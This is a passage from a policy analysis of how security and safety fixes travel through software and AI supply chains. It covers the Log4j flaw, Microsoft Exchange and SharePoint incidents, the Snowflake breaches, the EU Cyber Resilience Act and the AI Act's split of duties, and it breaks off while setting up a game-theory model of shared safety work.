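A thin film of dirt is a harder case because it might, without triggering a warning, shorten the distance at which a sensor can detect a pedestrian. The operator would see a car that had passed its checks, and the self-driving entity might never learn that the sensor was dirty. Somebody would have to compare cleaning records with data from many trips to find the pattern, and those records may belong to different companies. The Act allows regulations that require self-driving entities and operators to share information with private businesses,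 including manufacturers and insurers. Such a rule could give the maker of the driving system the evidence it needs even if it is neither the self-driving entity nor the operator.

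## Log4j: a free component inside other companies' products

Volkswagen knows that Mobileye supplies its driving system, and it can demand repairs by contract. Most commercial software, though, contains free components whose authors have no contract with the companies using them and often don't know who those companies are. The best-documented example is Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events such as logins and errors. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and anyone may build it into a product. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in Log4j, soon known as Log4Shell, that let outsiders take control of computers running the library.

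In July 2013 a user proposed a feature that allowed Log4j to look up information on other computers while writing a log entry, and supplied the code. Log4j's volunteers reviewed and accepted it. But Log4j didn't properly check where a lookup led, and programs routinely log text that strangers send them, such as usernames. An attacker could therefore send text that made Log4j fetch a program from the attacker's computer and run it. The flaw received the highest severity score, 10 out of 10, in the US government's vulnerability database.

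The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) is the fullest account of what followed. The Board, a government panel set up to study major cyber incidents, consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It concluded that a security expert who examined the feature in 2013 could have found the flaw, but the volunteers had no resources for such a review.

### Where the repair stalled

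For the repair to reach a customer, the volunteers had to fix the library, product makers had to include the fixed version, and customers had to install the updated products.

The volunteers repaired the flaw quickly, releasing a new version on 10 December 2021, 16 days after an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it. They had planned to release it later, but on 9 December they learned that people were discussing the flaw on the messaging app WeChat. As is common in open-source projects, they had worked on the repair in public, where attackers could read it. According to *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026), the first repair did not fully protect some unusual configurations. The volunteers released three more versions by 28 December as researchers found further flaws, so companies that had just finished updating had to update again.

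Product makers varied more in how quickly they included the repair. *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning* found that a selection of open-source projects took 5.83 days on average, and that the Arduino programming tool took 12. Security engineers told the Board that when a supplier had no update available, they deleted the faulty file, blocked suspicious traffic or disconnected machines.

Many customers did not know they had Log4j. Suppose a hospital buys an appointment system that contains another company's reporting tool, which in turn contains Log4j. The hospital knows who sold it the appointment system, but only the makers of the reporting tool chose Log4j. Log4j is beyond what Cobbe and colleagues call the hospital's "accountability horizon". The volunteers couldn't warn the hospital either, because nobody had a list of Log4j's users. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had to compile a public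 list of affected products with the help of outside researchers.

Even customers who found Log4j had to decide whether to risk breaking a working system by updating it. One US cabinet department told the Board it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about a year's work for 16 people. The effort delayed other work, including fixes for other flaws, and contributed to burnout among security staff.

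In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from the Log4j flaw and similar ones. The Board heard anecdotal reports that the warning had prompted many companies to act. The warning put legal pressure on the companies that used Log4j, and only they could update their own systems.

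The Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and attackers seemed to have used the flaw less than many experts had predicted. But many organisations did not record such attacks and nobody collected the reports centrally, so the Board could not be sure. It called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" that would remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer.

Attackers were still using the flaw almost five years after the fix. The security company Kaspersky found that hackers broke into a Russian software developer through an unpatched copy of vCenter, a program for managing servers (Reyes, 2026, *BO Team Used Log4Shell to Breach a Russian Developer*). They reached the machine the developer used to sign its software, a step that assures customers that an update is genuine. By not updating another company's product, the developer may have put its own customers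 at risk.

### How much vulnerable Log4j remains

The most recent figures come from Sonatype, an American company that runs Maven Central, the main public store of Java components. Its report *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) counted nearly 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025, and about 13% of them were versions with the flaw. The share was 29% in India, 28% in China and 9% in the United States. In December 2026, Woollacott reported in *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* that the worldwide share had fallen to about 10%, which is still millions of downloads a month.

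Downloads are a poor guide to how many computers are at risk. An automated system may download the same version every time it rebuilds a program, while a server that hasn't been updated since 2020 adds nothing to the count. Sonatype also sells tools for managing vulnerable components, so it benefits if companies worry about them.

A scan of actual applications gave a lower figure. IT Pro's *Log4j* reports that in 2023 the security company Veracode found 38,278 applications with some version of Log4j at 3,866 organisations, and that 2.8% of those applications had the original flaw. But organisations that have their software scanned are probably more careful than most. The number of vulnerable systems is unknown, partly because the people running them may not know about Log4j.

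### Why updates take so long

The peer-reviewed study *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traced the dependencies among 541,753 Java libraries. It counted a library as affected if its latest version depended on a vulnerable Log4j, directly or through other libraries. Of the libraries that had ever been affected, 65% still were after three months. The share took 308 days to fall to 50%.

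They also examined 9,220 reasonably popular Java projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Of the 973 that used Log4j's core library, 392 (40%) still had a vulnerable version 15 months after the flaw became public. Some of these projects may have been safe in practice, since a program can contain faulty code without ever running it.

Developers who had never chosen Log4j were the slowest to get rid of it. After 15 months, libraries were still publishing new versions with the flaw, and 94% of those versions got Log4j through another library. Java developers nearly always specify one preferred version of each component, so a repaired version does not replace the old one automatically. In the hospital's appointment system, the makers of the reporting tool would have to specify the new Log4j and release an update. The appointment system's makers would then have to adopt that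 update, or replace Log4j themselves and risk breaking the reporting tool.

*Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging figures, with 73% of packages updating Log4j within three months and 95% within a year. But those percentages appear to cover only the 2,210 packages that did update, so they exclude the worst cases, packages that had not updated. In the same study, packages with frequent releases tended to update Log4j sooner.

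Automation could remove much of the delay. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, followed 832 flaws in Java libraries and observed 1,677 cases in which a project adopted the fix. The median delay was 10.4 days for projects that had set up Dependabot, a program that proposes routine updates, and 110.6 days for those that had not. Projects that set up such a tool are probably better maintained anyway, so Dependabot may not account for the whole difference.

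Only 8.5% of the adoptions came from projects that had Dependabot's routine updates switched on at the time. Hasan and colleagues sampled the discussions attached to the updates and found that only 7% mentioned the flaw. Most of these projects seem to have received the fix because they were updating anyway.

### Ingredient lists for software

After the Log4j vulnerability, governments and companies promoted the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program. A hospital with a complete SBOM for every product it owned could search those lists for Log4j in minutes, instead of writing to each vendor and waiting for a reply.

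In 2021, software bills of materials (SBOMs) were not yet developed enough for customers to rely on them to find Log4j. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used SBOMs, and none reported having found Log4j that way. Some lists left out the version number, which customers need to tell whether a copy has the flaw. SBOMs also described components inconsistently, which made them hard to search automatically.

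With a better list of components, the hospital would know that its appointment system contains Log4j, but it would still have to wait for the vendor's update, test it and install it when the clinic could do without the system. According to Sonatype, many scanning tools already produce long lists of flaws with little advice on what to do, and developers learn to ignore them. Sonatype also says product managers get credit for new features, not for replacing a logging library.

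The workload is also likely to grow as AI finds more flaws. Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026), on a newer flaw in Java software, and Sonatype's *A Reported Log4j RCE Is More Complicated Than It Looks* both discuss how AI affects the way people discover or disclose flaws. Finding flaws faster helps customers only if they and the product makers can keep up with the repairs.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

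The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes the manufacturer of the finished product responsible for the components inside it, including free ones. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, such as baby monitors. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

From then on, a manufacturer must take care in choosing components and repair flaws in them for as long as it supports the product, normally at least five years. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component and share any repair it writes. Where suitable, products must install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. Automatic updates deal with the last step of the Log4j repair, which an ingredient list cannot do. A manufacturer that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide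 turnover, whichever is higher.

Volunteers who write free software without trying to make money from it have no duties under the Act. Organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use, as the Apache Software Foundation probably does, count as "stewards". They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they cannot be fined. This division is sensible because a manufacturer earns money from the product and can update it, while a volunteer who faced large fines might stop maintaining the library.

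The Act requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM, but it only has to list the components they included directly. Zhang and colleagues found that Log4j persisted mostly in software that included it indirectly. The appointment system's makers could therefore list the reporting tool and leave out Log4j, although they would still be responsible for fixing the flaw. They also don't have to publish the list, so the hospital might never see it.

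The duty to report took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days of a repair or workaround becoming available. Stewards will have to report from December 2027, to the extent that they help develop the product.

Reports go to a national response team and normally also to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. In 2021, such reports would have given officials the central record of attacks that the Board lacked. They would probably also have included thousands of notices about the same flaw, many from companies still checking which of their products contained it.

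There is little early experience to judge by, and ENISA does not appear to have published the number of reports so far. Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a basic first version in which companies have to type each report into a web form in English and may have to resubmit it if they pick the wrong national team. Many companies may not know about the duty to report. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, a larger share than the year before.

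### How far the comparison with AI holds

Log4j is most like an AI model whose developer has published the weights. A model the developer hosts differs from Log4j in several ways that affect repairs.

| Question | Log4j | AI model with published weights | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier change copies already in use? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the supplier know who uses it? | No | Usually not | It knows its direct customers |
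| How can a customer tell that a flaw is gone? | By the version number | By testing | By testing |
| Does the supplier earn money from users? | No | Usually not directly | Yes |

Microsoft's Exchange email server is a better test of how much central repair helps, because Microsoft both sells and operates the same software. AI companies often let customers stay on an older version of a model for a while, because a new model may disrupt a product that worked well with the old one. This brings back some of the delay in repairs, but the companies can set a date on which the old version stops working, whereas nobody can switch off the old copies of Log4j.

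It is harder to confirm that a repair has worked with AI. Log4j's volunteers could identify the faulty feature and disable it, and customers could then check that they had the new version. FoloToy's talking bear drifted into sexual subjects during long conversations, and no single line of code was responsible. Retraining the model might make this rarer without ending it, and might introduce other faults. If the bear still went wrong in one long conversation out of every 1,000, a tester who tried 100 long conversations would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The toymaker would therefore have to keep testing and monitoring the bear after each update, so an AI component leaves the integrator with more work than Log4j did.

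The argument for sparing volunteers is also much weaker for AI suppliers. Log4j's maintainers could not afford a security review in 2013, but OpenAI and Google can pay for extensive testing and charge their customers for it. Companies that give their model weights away, as Meta has done, are not volunteers either.

The Cyber Resilience Act would address only part of the problem, because it is about cybersecurity. If FoloToy sold its bear in the EU and a hacker exploited a flaw to speak to children through it, the company would have to report that within 24 hours, but it would have no such duty if the bear brought up sex by itself.

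## Microsoft Exchange and SharePoint: the same software sold and operated

Log4j's volunteers could fix their own code but not the copies inside other companies' products. Microsoft has this problem only with customers who run its software themselves. An organisation can install Exchange, which handles email, or SharePoint, which stores and shares documents, on its own computers and maintain it there. Or it can subscribe to Exchange Online or SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs. Comparing the security of the two versions is about as close as the software industry gets to a controlled experiment.

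### Two attacks on customers' own servers

In early 2021 attackers broke into Exchange servers through several flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Microsoft blamed a state-affiliated group it calls Hafnium and released updates on 2 March. Microsoft's *Guidance for partners on critical Exchange Server security updates* lists the 2013, 2016 and 2019 versions as vulnerable and states that Exchange Online was not affected. Microsoft also urged its partners, which sell and maintain its products, to update any servers they managed for customers. A business with such a partner had a form of managed integration and could leave the update to the partner. Other businesses had to install the update themselves, and their servers stayed vulnerable until they did.

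The SharePoint attacks of July 2025 followed the same pattern. Microsoft's regular July update had only partly closed the flaws, and attackers got around it. Microsoft published a warning on 19 July. GCVE's *Microsoft Sharepoint* (2025), which copies an early version of that warning, shows that no full fix existed yet. By 21 July Microsoft had released updates for all three SharePoint versions it still supported, according to its *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025).

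Customers then had to install the update (two updates for some versions), turn on a feature that lets antivirus software inspect incoming requests, and replace their servers' machine keys. A SharePoint server uses these secret keys to check that data coming back to it is genuine. An intruder who had copied them could go on forging that data after the update, so installing the update alone might not have kept intruders out. Microsoft advised customers that couldn't turn on the antivirus feature to consider disconnecting their servers from the internet until they had installed the update. The 2010 and 2013 versions were vulnerable too, but Microsoft no longer supported them and told customers to move to a newer version.

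SharePoint Online customers had none of this work to do. SMU (2025), a university in Texas, told its staff and students that they could "breathe easy" because Microsoft's teams looked after the servers.

Microsoft did not say in its guidance how many organisations the attackers had broken into. A full count would have been hard to make because much of the evidence was on servers Microsoft didn't run.

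### Why the hosted versions may have escaped

Microsoft stated that SharePoint Online was unaffected but did not explain why. The hosted version may not have contained the faulty code. If so, the incident is little evidence that Microsoft looks after servers better than its customers do, because a customer running the hosted version's code on its own computers would have been just as safe.

Alternatively, the hosted version may have had the flaw, and Microsoft may have fixed it early or kept attackers away from it with other defences. That would be an advantage of operating the service. The guidance doesn't specify how much code the two versions share, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of Microsoft's maintenance from the effect of different software.

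A list of known flaws will also make hosted software look safer than it is. Microsoft has to announce a flaw in installed software so that customers know to install the update. But cloud companies do not always disclose a flaw that they can repair without their customers' help, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The 2021 and 2025 attacks still show that customers who had bought the installed version had to do the repair work.

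### The stolen key to Exchange Online

The Board, the government panel that had earlier investigated Log4j, was reviewing an attack on Exchange Online, the version of Exchange that Microsoft operates. A hacking group linked to the Chinese government began reading email there in May 2023. The Board identified no victims among customers running their own Exchange servers.

Exchange Online lets in anyone whose software presents a valid token, a digital pass that Microsoft's login system signs with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could sign their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, but because of a second mistake Exchange Online also accepted it for company and government accounts. As a result, the hackers could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

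The attackers used this ability selectively, against 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. They read the email of the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them after this process contributed to a major outage that year. It had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams that an old key was still active. Other large cloud companies had better protection. Google, for example, recorded many of the passes it issued so that it could recognise one it had not issued. When the Board finished its review in March 2024,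 Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

An intruder who steals the machine keys from one organisation's SharePoint server can attack that organisation, whereas the 2016 key exposed every Exchange Online customer, including those with excellent security departments.

### A customer noticed, using logs that cost extra

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft on 15 and 16 June 2023, about a month after it began. The department's security staff had written an automatic alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual programs opening officials' mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence.

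Few if any of the other victims had bought that licence. The licence alone wouldn't have been enough to detect the attack, because the log was so large that few organisations analysed it in detail, and the State Department had spent three years learning what normal activity looked like. Still, when the cybersecurity agency CISA recreated the attack, it concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in this log. If Microsoft had been recording the log for all its customers, the evidence would have existed for every victim.

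The Commerce Department's cheaper licence did not include Microsoft's more detailed logging. On 23 June, Microsoft told the department that the hackers had taken data two days earlier. Logs that Microsoft later supplied showed that they had first got in on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the better logging for the department, but it had not collected the same detail for the weeks before. British victims also lacked that detail, so Britain's cybersecurity agency could not check Microsoft's account of when the hackers had been active.

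Microsoft and the State Department also each knew something the other didn't. Microsoft could work out that somebody had forged the passes. The State Department could see that the hackers had chosen people preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing, which helped it understand what the hackers wanted. A customer can contribute this kind of knowledge only if the supplier gives it records to examine.

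The Board recommended a minimum standard under which cloud companies would give customers security logs showing every access to their data, including access by the cloud company itself, for at least six months at no extra charge. By the time it reported, Microsoft had already begun to change its practice of charging extra for security logs. Similarly, a company that builds on a hosted AI model may pay for a safety team and still miss misuse if the useful logs come only with a more expensive plan.

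### Only Microsoft could lock the hackers out

Customers could not repair the fault. The key belonged to Microsoft, and changing passwords did not help because the forged passes worked without one. An organisation could investigate, suspend a mailbox or stop using the service. The British agency spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft at first suspected that the hackers had stolen genuine passes from phones and laptops.

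Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, eight days after the State Department contacted it. Almost immediately, the hackers started sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests they had lost access. By 3 July Microsoft had also replaced other signing keys and fixed the mistake that let a consumer key open business accounts. Customers didn't have to install anything, whereas in the SharePoint attacks every organisation had to replace its own keys, and one that never heard the news or had no technical staff might not have done so.

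| Question | SharePoint on customers' servers, 2025 | Exchange Online, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could write the repair? | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Who had to put it in place? | Each customer | Microsoft, for everyone at once |
| Who held the keys that needed replacing? | Each customer | Microsoft |
| What could a customer do before the repair? | Add defences or disconnect the server | Suspend a mailbox or leave the service |

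Microsoft was also the only company that could identify most of the victims, and it struggled to notify them. Some ignored its messages because they looked like spam. Congressman Don Bacon received an email telling him to change his password, thought it might be fraudulent, and learned from the FBI a month later that hackers had been in his account. The FBI eventually contacted every account owner it had identified.

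Microsoft's public explanations were worse. In September 2023 it announced that the hackers had probably taken the key from a file saved when one of its systems crashed. It soon realised that it had found no such file containing the key, and admitted this to the Board in November. It did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions. For six months its customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. As with Cruise's crash, the operator held the evidence and outsiders had to press for it.

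### Snowflake and the second login check

Cloud companies call the division of work between themselves and their customers "shared responsibility". Runtime's *The Snowflake breaches are exposing the limits of cloud security's shared-responsibility model* explains Microsoft's version as a sliding scale. A customer that runs software on its own computers manages everything, while one that subscribes to a finished service manages very little. The subscriber usually still decides who has an account and how they log in, and hackers exploited this part of the customers' work in the 2024 Snowflake breaches.

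Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. From April 2024 or earlier, criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that the security company Mandiant counted about 165 affected organisations and traced the passwords to malware on computers that Snowflake did not own. Some of the passwords were several years old, according to CyberScoop. The thieves took 560 million customer records from Ticketmaster.

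A second login check, such as a code from a phone, would have made a stolen password much less useful. Snowflake offered one, but each user had to switch it on themselves. In iTWire's *Snowflake admins can now make MFA mandatory, thank goodness* (2024), David Williams, a former Snowflake account administrator, recalls repeatedly asking colleagues to enrol and adds, "I had no power to turn it on for anyone but myself".

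Snowflake blamed its customers' lack of a second login check, and it was partly right. Customers could also have changed old passwords and restricted the networks from which people logged in. But Snowflake left the second check to customers without giving their administrators the obvious tool, a way to enforce it. Most vendors of hosted business software do provide one, according to a comment quoted by CIO Dive.

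In July 2024, after the thefts, Snowflake announced that it was moving the decision from individual users to their employers. It later took over the decision itself, promising to block password-only logins from November 2025. It missed that date, and Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* sets out a slower timetable.

| Date | Change, as Snowflake announced or planned it |
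|---|---|
| July 2024 | Administrators can require a second check. Snowflake's website reminds users who haven't enrolled |
| October 2024 | New customer accounts require it by default |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Everyone using a password on Snowflake's own website needs it |
| May to July 2026 | All newly created users need it, even if they connect through other software |
| August to October 2026 | All remaining users need it, and automated programs can no longer log in with passwords |

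Snowflake said it extended the last deadline because customers found the original stages too complex. Many had automated programs that logged in with a password and needed rebuilding. Trial accounts, and the limited accounts that customers create for outside readers, remained exempt. As the operator, Snowflake could change the rule for everybody, but it needed more than two years to do so without breaking its customers' work. OpenAI is at an earlier stage with its safety identifiers, which are still optional.

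Snowflake had described its "shared responsibility" model as one that kept customers' obligations to a minimum, but it now prefers the term "shared destiny". The change of default matters more than the new name, because a customer that does nothing now gets the safer setting.

Courts have not settled who should pay. In October 2025, a federal judge in Montana found that consumers had the right to sue Snowflake and let their case continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that parents and students from Los Angeles could also pursue claims of negligence and breach of consumer protection law. Neither ruling found Snowflake at fault.

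Snowflake's customers have faced claims as well. The US District Court for the District of Montana's *Amended Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval* provisionally accepted a $10 million settlement by Advance Auto Parts, a chain of car-parts shops. The same court's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) records that the people suing over that company's data then dropped their claims against Snowflake, so the customer's settlement also ended the operator's exposure to this group.

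### Choudhary's model of software quality

Economists have asked whether a company that rents out software has more reason to improve it than one that sells copies. Choudhary (2007), in *Comparison of Software Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service*, modelled a publisher with no competitors. Customers with a perpetual licence pay once to use the software indefinitely and can pay again for upgrades, while subscribers pay for as long as they use it. New features also reach customers differently under the two arrangements, and this difference changes how much the publisher invests in development.

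Choudhary found that subscription leads to more investment under most conditions. The software is then better, the publisher earns more, and society as a whole is better off.

A simplified example, with invented numbers and much less detail than Choudhary's model, gives the intuition. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 customers and could make an improvement worth $10 a year to each of them for the next three years. If it sells licences, it puts the improvement in a paid upgrade a year from now. By then the improvement has two useful years left, so the publisher can charge at most $20 for it. If 40% of customers buy the upgrade, it earns:

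400 × $20 = $8,000

If it sells subscriptions, it can give the improvement to everybody at once and charge each customer up to $10 a year more:

1,000 × $10 × 3 = $30,000

If the improvement costs $20,000 to develop, only the subscription publisher will make it.

The result of this example can reverse if subscribers have signed contracts that fix the price. The improvement then brings in money only by keeping customers who would otherwise leave. Suppose a subscription costs $100 a year and 20 customers would leave without the improvement. Keeping them is worth:

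20 × $100 × 3 = $6,000

That is less than the $8,000 from selling upgrades. A licence owner can keep using the old version, so the publisher has to offer an upgrade worth buying, whereas a subscriber who finds it hard to leave pays whether or not the software improves. In this example, the licence publisher has the stronger incentive to make the improvement if it would stop 26 or fewer subscribers from leaving.

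*A Model of Competition Between Perpetual Software and Software as a Service* models an established seller of licences facing a subscription rival and finds that competition does not always leave consumers better off.

The Microsoft cases fit Choudhary's starting point, that improvements spread differently when software is sold than when it is operated. Microsoft could fix Exchange Online for everyone, while SharePoint's users had to install fixes themselves. The cases are much weaker evidence about investment, because Microsoft pays to develop both versions and the cases don't show how it divides the money.

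Unlike a feature that customers choose to pay for, replacing the 2016 key would have brought in little extra revenue. It would have protected every subscriber, but hardly any of them would have known. Customers did notice the outage that replacing keys had helped to cause, so a company that mainly wants satisfied subscribers might well stop replacing keys, as Microsoft did. A company that sells licences may have no better reason to fix such a problem, since customers expect free security updates for supported software.

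A subscription company can also charge extra for safety features. Microsoft made money by including the log that exposed the hackers in its premium licence, which gave the company a reason to leave the log out of cheaper plans. Snowflake's second login check was free but optional, so customers didn't have to change how they logged in. About three months after the first known attack, Snowflake let administrators require the check. By then, its customers had seen the damage a stolen password could do.

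## The EU AI Act and a mathematical model of divided safety duties

Snowflake tightened its login rules only after the thefts, whereas the EU's AI Act assigns safety duties in advance, according to each company's role. A company that changes how it sells AI may therefore also change its legal duties.

Suppose a developer licenses a general-purpose language model to a recruitment-software company, which builds a tool that reads and ranks job applications. A supermarket chain uses the tool to decide whom to interview. The tool might rank women lower for warehouse jobs or mark down anyone with a gap in their work history, and the rejected applicants would probably never find out.

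### Three companies behind a hiring tool

Under the Act, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and the recruitment company is the provider of an AI system. The supermarket chain is a deployer, a business that uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and others. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers outside the EU if they put their models or systems on the EU market.

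The Act classes AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which puts most of the work on the recruitment company.

| Company | Role in the Act | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model for regulators and for companies building on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 |
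| The same developer, if its model is among the most capable | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also test the model, including by trying to break its safeguards, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| Recruitment company | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Manage risks, test the tool, check data for bias, design it so that people can oversee it, write instructions, monitor it after sale | 2 December 2027 |
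| Supermarket chain | Deployer of a high-risk AI system | Follow the instructions, put competent people in charge, monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, tell workers and applicants about it (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |

The extra duties in Article 55 would do little for a rejected applicant because they concern very large-scale harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The recruitment company therefore has the main duty to make the ranking fair, although it did not train the model and cannot see most of its training data. The company also carries out the required assessment of its hiring tool without an outside inspector.

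### When the customer becomes the provider

The recruitment company is a provider from the start because it develops the tool and sells it under its own name. Under Article 25, the supermarket chain can also become a provider in three ways: by rebranding a system, modifying it substantially, or repurposing it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

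The chain would be rebranding if it put its own name on the hiring tool, although the two companies can then divide the duties differently by contract. It might be modifying the tool substantially if it retrained the ranking on its own past hiring decisions. The third way is the easiest to do by accident. If the chain's personnel department uses an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants, the chatbot becomes a high-risk system and the chain becomes its provider. The chain then has to do the testing and documentation that the recruitment company would otherwise have done.

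Fine-tuning a licensed model rarely makes a customer the provider of the model itself. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing used to train the original model, far more than a recruitment company would use.

When a customer takes over as provider of a system, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that version, but it must help the new one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant.

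The original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can meet this condition with a sentence in its terms of use. The exception is fair to a company that never meant its chatbot to judge job applicants, but it leaves customers who ignore the terms with the least help with a high-risk system. Customers do ignore such terms, and some makers of AI toys seem to have ignored Google's.

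### What the companies must tell each other

Article 53 requires a model's developer to give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand what it can and cannot do. A company building a homework tutor and one building a hiring tool can use the same documentation, so it may contain nothing about how the model treats gaps in a work history.

Article 25 fills part of this gap. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added suppliers of an "AI model", so the article now clearly covers the developer. The agreement resembles those carmakers sign with their suppliers under ISO 26262, but the Act does not specify which tests each company must do. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the AI Act, may recommend voluntary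 standard terms. A small recruitment company may have to accept whatever terms a large developer offers.

Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from the written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. This is awkward for developers that publish their models' weights, because they may not know that a recruitment company, for example, is using their model.

Information about faults also has to reach the company that can fix them. If the supermarket chain discovers that the tool is rejecting qualified women, Article 26 requires it to tell the recruitment company and the authorities and to stop using the tool. But Articles 25 and 26 do not require the recruitment company to tell the developer, which is the only company that can retrain the model. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does require this for security flaws in components.

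### One company in every role

A developer that built the hiring tool itself and used it to screen its own applicants would have the duties of all three companies. The Act exempts some models that a company uses purely internally, but not when the use affects people's rights, as hiring does. The developer would not need a written agreement with itself, and its engineers could retrain the model if they found that it ranked women unfairly.

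Its regulator would change as well. With three separate companies, the AI Office supervises the model, and national authorities supervise the hiring tool and the supermarket chain. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. It also supervises deployers within that group. Exceptions apply, particularly for industries with their own regulators.

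A single regulator could trace a fault in the hiring tool to the model without asking another authority for its files. If the developer sold the tool to the supermarket chain, a national authority would still supervise the chain.

### Which duties apply now

At the end of 2026, only the developer's duties under this arrangement are in force. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission says it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an API or to the source code.

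The recruitment company's and supermarket chain's duties were due to start on the same day in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The delay also covers Article 25, so the written agreement is not yet compulsory. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. In the meantime, these companies must still obey other laws, including those against discrimination.

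Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

Many hiring tools will still be exempt in December 2027. A company that lawfully put a tool on the market before that date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives the recruitment company a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the tool fairer. It is unclear whether replacing the licensed model with a newer one would count as a significant change.

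California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, impose duties on the developers of the most capable models. Neither law imposes comparable duties on a company that only builds a hiring tool on such a model, or on an employer that uses the tool.

### A game with a generalist and a specialist

Lawmakers must decide whether to set safety requirements for the developer, for the company that builds the product, or for both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this choice with game theory, the mathematics of how self-interested parties respond to one another.

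In their game, a generalist, such as the model's developer, raises the technology's safety from zero to a level b0. A specialist, such as the recruitment company, then raises it to b1. Buyers pay r for each unit of final safety, and the two companies share this revenue. The generalist's share is d, which they agree on before either starts work. The cost of each company's work rises with the square of its effort, so going twice as far costs four times as much. The numbers c0 and c1 set how expensive the work is for each of them. Their profits are:

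U_G = d × r × b1 − c0 × b0²

U_D = (1 − d) × r × b1 − c1 × (b1 − b0)²

U_G is the generalist's profit and U_D is the specialist's. Suppose r, c0 and c1 are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, so d is 1/2.

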